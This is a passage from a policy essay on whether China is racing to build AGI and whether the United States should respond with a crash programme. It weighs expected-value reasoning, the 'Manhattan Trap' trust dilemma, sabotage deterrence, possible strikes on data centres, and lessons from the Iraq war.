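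China's decisions about chip imports suggest that it is not urgently racing to build AGI. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, but in early 2026 Chinese officials were discouraging or delaying those imports, apparently to help Huawei build its chip business. A government trying to reach AGI within a few years would probably take every good chip it could get. The policy is weaker evidence against a long-term ambition to build AGI, since a government preparing for a longer contest might accept a delay to stop depending on American suppliers.

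Some Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it his company's goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that Alibaba was pursuing AGI and eventually superintelligence. These statements are good evidence of the companies' goals, but they do not show that the state shares them, just as OpenAI's founding aim of building AGI did not show that the US government had a programme to build it. The distinction between company and state is less sharp in China, where the party can direct private companies when it chooses, but anyone claiming that it has done so still needs evidence.

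The most recent scholarly assessment, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026), concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". It finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and says China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to get there first. It also quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is racing is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

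Ó hÉigeartaigh's point helps explain why Americans hear the claim so often, but it is not evidence about China's plans. The lack of secrecy is more relevant, though it is still an argument from what outsiders have not seen, and a secret programme would be designed to escape their notice. But that possibility is not evidence that the programme exists. The CIA made that mistake when it took the failure to find mobile laboratories in Iraq as a sign that they were well hidden. An AGI programme would also probably need enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than a few trailers.

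Rendall and colleagues make a narrower claim than critics of the race narrative sometimes need, because theirs covers only superintelligence and only the present. They cite a 2025 news report that Chinese figures were starting to talk about superintelligence, and they think China could feel compelled to race if the belief in a race takes hold. Public evidence does not support Helberg's statement that China "is racing towards AGI" if he means a state programme. The statement is partly true if he means companies such as DeepSeek, but their work hardly justifies a government project in response.

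### The DeepSeek dispute

In November 2024 Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, drew on the physicist Steve Hsu to argue that China was not racing to AGI and would instead be a fast follower, copying what American companies had shown to work. Two months later DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It performed close to the best American models and surprised many people who had thought Chinese companies were far behind.

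Critics said the sceptics had been wrong and would not admit it. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, a post by one of these critics on the discussion site LessWrong, collected earlier predictions. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against racing to AGI, had said there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. Another commentator had written that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete with the United States on AGI. Leahy replied that his remark was two years old and that other countries had since joined a race that American companies had started.

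The critic had also put Lovely on the list. Lovely answered that he had said only that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had offered no evidence that China was racing toward AGI, not that China wasn't. He thought R1 was impressive but had not advanced the frontier, except perhaps in performance for the price. He also did not think that one company's strong model showed that the country was racing. "The US isn't racing toward AGI either," he wrote, although some American companies were.

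When the critic asked what would change his mind, Lovely suggested a dramatic step, such as China concentrating large amounts of computing power in government-owned or government-contracted projects. The critic thought this was quibbling over definitions because, in his view, China had caught up with or without a central programme. But Lovely's test is reasonable for the question the commission raised. The commission had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the matching Chinese threat would be a similar one. From what outsiders can see, Chinese AI looks quite different. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of competing developers that take turns in the lead.

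The critic was right that some sceptics had badly underestimated Chinese companies, and later models such as Kimi K3 have made that mistake even clearer. Lovely accepted that part of Gwern's comment had not held up well, and he thought DeepSeek's success had made the Chinese Communist Party more interested in AGI. Evidence from 2024 about China's intentions may therefore be out of date.

The prediction that Chinese companies would quickly follow American ones has held up better. Interconnects describes DeepSeek as extremely quick to adopt reasoning models after the first American one, and Kimi K3 as a successful scaling-up of known methods. Qi, who wants Chinese companies to succeed, asks whether they can keep following this way now that American companies are trying to limit what competitors learn from their models. He suspects that the American lead is growing partly because AI systems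 are beginning to help improve their successors.

### How Aschenbrenner's predictions about China have fared

Readers who revisited Aschenbrenner's essays in 2026 gave him some credit for warning that China could catch up, since Chinese companies are far more competitive than they were when he wrote. They were more critical of his forecasts of how China would do so.

Aschenbrenner expected open-source models to fade as the leading companies kept their methods secret. One scorecard calls this his clearest error, because Chinese open-weight models were by then only three to six months behind the frontier. Its author wondered whether that verdict was too harsh after a reader pointed out how much Chinese models owe to distillation. If the House chairmen are right about the scale of that copying, Aschenbrenner was right that China would draw on American work. But he expected it to steal algorithms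 and model weights, whereas Chinese companies have been able to learn a great deal just by collecting American models' answers.

By the spring of 2026, no public evidence had emerged that the Chinese state had stolen the weights of a leading model, though one reviewer pointed out that successful espionage might not have come to light so soon. Chinese chipmakers had also progressed more slowly than the reviewer expected.

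The reviewers found the least support for the prediction of Aschenbrenner's that matters most here, that China would mount an extraordinary national effort. They found that budgets were small by American standards, state support was modest, and the government was holding up imports of chips that Chinese companies wanted. Aschenbrenner can reply that he predicted such an effort only "if and when" the party woke up to AGI. That is consistent with what he wrote, but it sets no date after which we could say his prediction had failed.

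## Whether a possible Chinese lead justifies racing

The third premise was that acting on a false claim about China would be damaging and hard to undo. People who want the United States to race can accept that nobody has shown that China is racing. They think losing would be so much worse than racing needlessly that the government should not wait to find out.

### The case for not waiting

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort because he expects the Communist Party to take notice as AI companies become worth $10 trillion and build $1 trillion computing clusters. By the time a Chinese programme became obvious, it might be too late to respond. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the USCC proposal, told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be "the first mover".

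*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes racing, gives a clear numerical example of this reasoning. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad because China would either lose control too or gain military dominance. Going ahead then cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%. A government that cares above all about its own survival would race, even though China probably won't build superintelligence in this example.

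This reasoning differs from the one percent doctrine attributed to Dick Cheney, which treats a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty. In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (July 2025), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris recalls that Cheney was worried by war games in which a smallpox attack on an American city killed millions. It is worth spending a great deal of money to prevent a 1% chance of that. But a government that treats 1% as 100% ignores the other 99% of cases, in which there is no threat and the response does harm without any benefit. Jeffrey Sachs made the same complaint about Iraq and Huawei.

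### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. The numbers are purely illustrative, and it needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that China is already racing.
- B is the benefit of racing if it is.
- C is the cost of the American programme.
- q is the chance that the programme provokes a Chinese race that would not otherwise have happened.
- D is the damage from that provoked race.

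Racing is worthwhile if its expected benefit, pB, is greater than the cost of the programme, C, plus the expected damage from provoking a rival that was not racing, (1 − p)qD.

| Assumptions | Racing pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| B = 100, C = 5, q = 0.5, D = 60 | 27% |
| The same, but with no chance of provocation (q = 0) | 5% |
| B = 1,000, C = 5, q = 0.5, D = 60 | 3.4% |
| B = 1,000, C = 5, q = 0.5, D = 600 | 23% |

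Two people who agree that there is a 15% chance that China is racing could still disagree about what to do if only one of them expects an American programme to provoke China. At p = 1%, with q at 0.5 and D at 60, B would have to exceed 3,470 for racing to be worthwhile, about 35 times the figure in the first row. Under the one percent doctrine, p is treated as 1, so the provocation term disappears and racing is worthwhile whenever B is greater than C.

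The last two rows matter most for the precautionary case. Raising the benefit tenfold makes racing worthwhile even at a low probability. But if AI is powerful enough to make losing so terrible, a needless race to build it would probably be far more dangerous too. Once D also rises tenfold, the threshold returns almost to its original value.

The formula leaves out Aschenbrenner's main scenario, in which China is not racing now but will start later whatever the United States does. A head start would have some value in that case, which lowers the threshold. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting a year for better evidence, which favours delay unless a year's lead is decisive. RAND, an American research institute, has published a fuller mathematical model that policymakers can use to compare strategies, but anyone using such a model must still estimate how China would react.

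### How an American programme might start the race

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, thinks China would probably copy the United States. He argues in his response to Aschenbrenner that Chinese governments have often taken ideas from the West, including communism, market reform and the fears of overpopulation behind the one-child policy.

Hanania's best example is genetic engineering. After an outcry among Western ethicists, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, the first scientist to create a gene-edited baby, to three years in prison. Some Western supporters of the technology had predicted that China would use it to create super babies while Westerners held back on moral grounds. Hanania concludes that Chinese officials take cues from their peers abroad more than they calculate what would make China powerful, and he expects Beijing to treat AI mainly as a weapon if Washington does.

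Hanania thinks drawing China into a race would be bad however hard AI is to control. If control is hard, the United States could slow down by itself as long as China was not interested. If it is easy, the United States would be ahead anyway. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner about the danger of alerting China, Aschenbrenner acknowledged a difficult trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him. Hanania replies that even if Xi Jinping never reads the essays, China only has to notice American policymakers adopting their assumptions.

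Aschenbrenner answers that AI's success will alert China's leaders regardless. Hanania thinks they could realize this too late if superintelligence is only two or three years away, but he concedes that longer timelines would need a different analysis. The USCC proposal is also public, and Americans have been talking openly about an AGI race for two years. China would therefore probably learn less from further talk than it would have in 2024, though a large, funded programme would be new information.

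Some evidence suggests that Beijing's interest in AGI is growing. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is "moving up the priority list" of China's AI policy. He adds that it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and might never. This pattern is consistent with China copying the United States, as Hanania would expect, or with Chinese leaders simply watching the technology improve, as Aschenbrenner would.

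### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion without assuming that China imitates anyone. They accept the racing advocates' premises that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that such an advantage would have to include the power to defeat China's nuclear deterrent, so Chinese leaders would see an American project as a threat to their country's survival and have reason to sabotage or attack it before it was finished. They cite one war game in which countries that were falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

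They see three ways for the United States to avoid this, and each undermines the case for racing:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing.
- The Americans might hide the project, but it would use so much energy, equipment and skilled labour that China would probably find out.
- China might hold off because it expected to win. That would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

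Their other two objections concern what happens if the United States wins. The first is that an advantage over every other military would have to arrive very quickly, or rivals would catch up or intervene, and such rapid progress would leave engineers the least time to learn how to control the system. The second is that if engineers did learn to control it, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over other Americans, which would conflict with the aim of defending democracy.

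Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. On those numbers, holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than about 11% likely to do the same. The case for restraint depends on how much worse a race would be. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, the other side would have to be more than 50% likely to hold back.

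Some people doubt that trust would be enough. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, no matter what its rival does. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. That model fits better if a government believes it can win safely, because it would then be tempted to race even against a rival that held back.

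Katzke and Futerman hope that inspectors could verify an agreement, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. This is doubtful, because AI companies use the same kinds of chips and data centres for their most advanced research as for ordinary products.

Their argument is also weaker for anyone who rejects its assumptions. Stokes does not think AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to put it to use in its economy and armed forces. If he is right, an American programme would alarm China less, but finishing second would also do the US less harm, so it would have less reason to race.

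### How the possible measures differ

Much of the disagreement is about what racing would involve. Better security at AI laboratories is the easiest measure to justify. Hanania calls it "low hanging fruit" and suggests doing it quietly. It would help against any thief and give China little reason to start a programme. If it meant a loss of 0.5 in the worked example and provoked nobody, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. Extreme security is harder to justify. Katzke and Futerman warn that isolated computers and close surveillance could drive away talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in one place would make it easier to attack.

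Research funding is also fairly easy to reverse, and much of it would be worthwhile even if China had no interest in AGI. But the USCC proposal would also declare that the United States was racing to acquire AGI, which is the part most likely to alarm China. Congress could fund much of the same research without declaring a race.

Export controls on chips are harder to classify. Stokes recommends keeping American technology from helping China's AI development. A president could lift the controls quickly, but their effects would last longer because China has already responded by building up its own chip industry. Still, a government might want the controls simply to slow a military rival, even if it does not believe that China is racing to AGI.

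None of these measures is nearly as costly or permanent as the invasion of Iraq, so the comparison does not justify critics' opposition to all of them. Demanding strong evidence first is easier to justify when a measure is more dangerous and harder to reverse.

### Attacking Chinese data centres

A preventive attack would be much closer to the Iraq war. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, September 2026) reports that Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wanted the United States to prepare for attacks on Chinese data centres. The article quotes "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." It also quotes Stokes's suggestion that a country behind in the race could try sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

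Stokes's recommendation is more cautious than the headline. He wants officials to use a simulated scenario to rehearse when and how they might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he describes military strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China. He treats the arrival of AGI as an assumption for working out what might follow, not as a prediction.

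A strike on a Chinese data centre would repeat the central mistake over Iraq if officials misjudged what the centre was for. The aluminium tubes could work in a centrifuge, but Iraq wanted them for rockets. A large data centre could likewise train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and a satellite picture would not show which. The United States would be bombing a nuclear power based on that judgment. China could rebuild afterwards and would have strong reason to race.

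Some strategists nevertheless think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two versions of it. One is a prediction that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because rivals would threaten or sabotage the attempt. The other is a recommendation that both countries advance slowly and safely together under that threat.

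*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes the result as a hyperactive form of nuclear deterrence, with a "relentless danger of preemptive action". A country can usually tell when someone has attacked it with nuclear weapons, but under this doctrine it would have to act on an estimate of how close its rival was to superintelligence. Peace would depend on intelligence agencies getting such estimates right. An American project would also give China a reason to attack American data centres, perhaps on the basis of a wrong estimate.

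### When a shock gives one faction its chance

Shlegeris draws a different lesson from Iraq, about who gains influence after a crisis. Before September 2001, no group dominated the Bush administration. Some officials wanted to overthrow hostile governments, some worried about offending allies, and others focused on Russia and China. A circle of Republicans had been calling for regime change in Iraq since 1997, but Shlegeris thinks there was no chance of an invasion before the September 11 attacks.

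Iraq had nothing to do with the September 11 attacks, and the public was not demanding a US invasion. But the attacks seemed to confirm the general outlook of people who already wanted to invade and had a plan ready. One reader of the post added that sceptics at the time had been too literal, because they argued about whether Iraq was connected to the attacks instead of asking which officials the attacks had made more powerful.

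Shlegeris thinks an AI disaster could work the same way, even if it did not come close to threatening humanity's survival. If someone used AI to cause mass harm, for example, the people who gained influence might be those most worried about AI improving itself rapidly and taking over. He warns that they could choose bad policies or carry them out terribly. He works on AI safety, so he is partly warning people who share his fears. He also says he is not an expert on Iraq, and one reader thought he had neglected the role of oil.

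His warning applies equally to a faction alarmed about China. A striking new Chinese model or a major theft from an American laboratory could give supporters of a crash programme their opportunity, even if it did not show that China was racing. But the effect of such an event is hard to predict. The same reader who criticised the sceptics recalled that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave experts good reasons to want tighter chip controls, yet probably helped opponents of controls by making existing policy look ineffective.

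People who fear AI takeover should therefore face the same questions as people who fear China. They too can argue that a small chance of catastrophe justifies extreme action, and they can be wrong about how likely it is or what their remedy would cause. A temporary pause in training the most powerful models would be relatively easy to reverse. But bombing a foreign data centre would be equally dangerous whether the aim was to prevent a takeover or a Chinese victory.

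### Better evidence and plans made in advance

Kuiken told his fellow commissioners not to count on the intelligence agencies for warning. Another response is to improve the warning, and Stokes recommends a technically sophisticated system for tracking the inputs to AGI and when advanced models cross important performance thresholds. This would mostly help the agencies judge capability. To judge intention, they would also need evidence of what the Chinese government had ordered, who was paying for it and what officials expected it to achieve.

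They could also present that evidence in a way that leaves room for doubt. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's behaviour and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mixture of them. On Iraq, the agencies never produced an analysis that took seriously the possibility that Saddam had disarmed. An estimate on Chinese AI could include the strongest case that China is not seeking AGI, written by analysts who know the technology, along with a list of findings that would change the agencies' minds.

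Talks could reduce the uncertainty further. Chinese and American leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more discussions. Stokes wants AGI on the agenda. In Katzke and Futerman's terms, a useful first agreement would be a conditional promise by each country to hold back for as long as it could verify that the other was doing so.

Officials can also rehearse their decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises that RAND runs to prepare the government for AGI. Participants work through an acute national security or economic crisis with someone playing the national security adviser. Such exercises could include a false alarm, in which the first reports of a Chinese breakthrough turn out to be wrong. A reader commenting on *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* called for investment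 in clear plans for governing AI after a first serious incident, and complained that very little good work on them exists. Those plans should specify what evidence would justify each measure, so that no faction can use the shock itself as proof.
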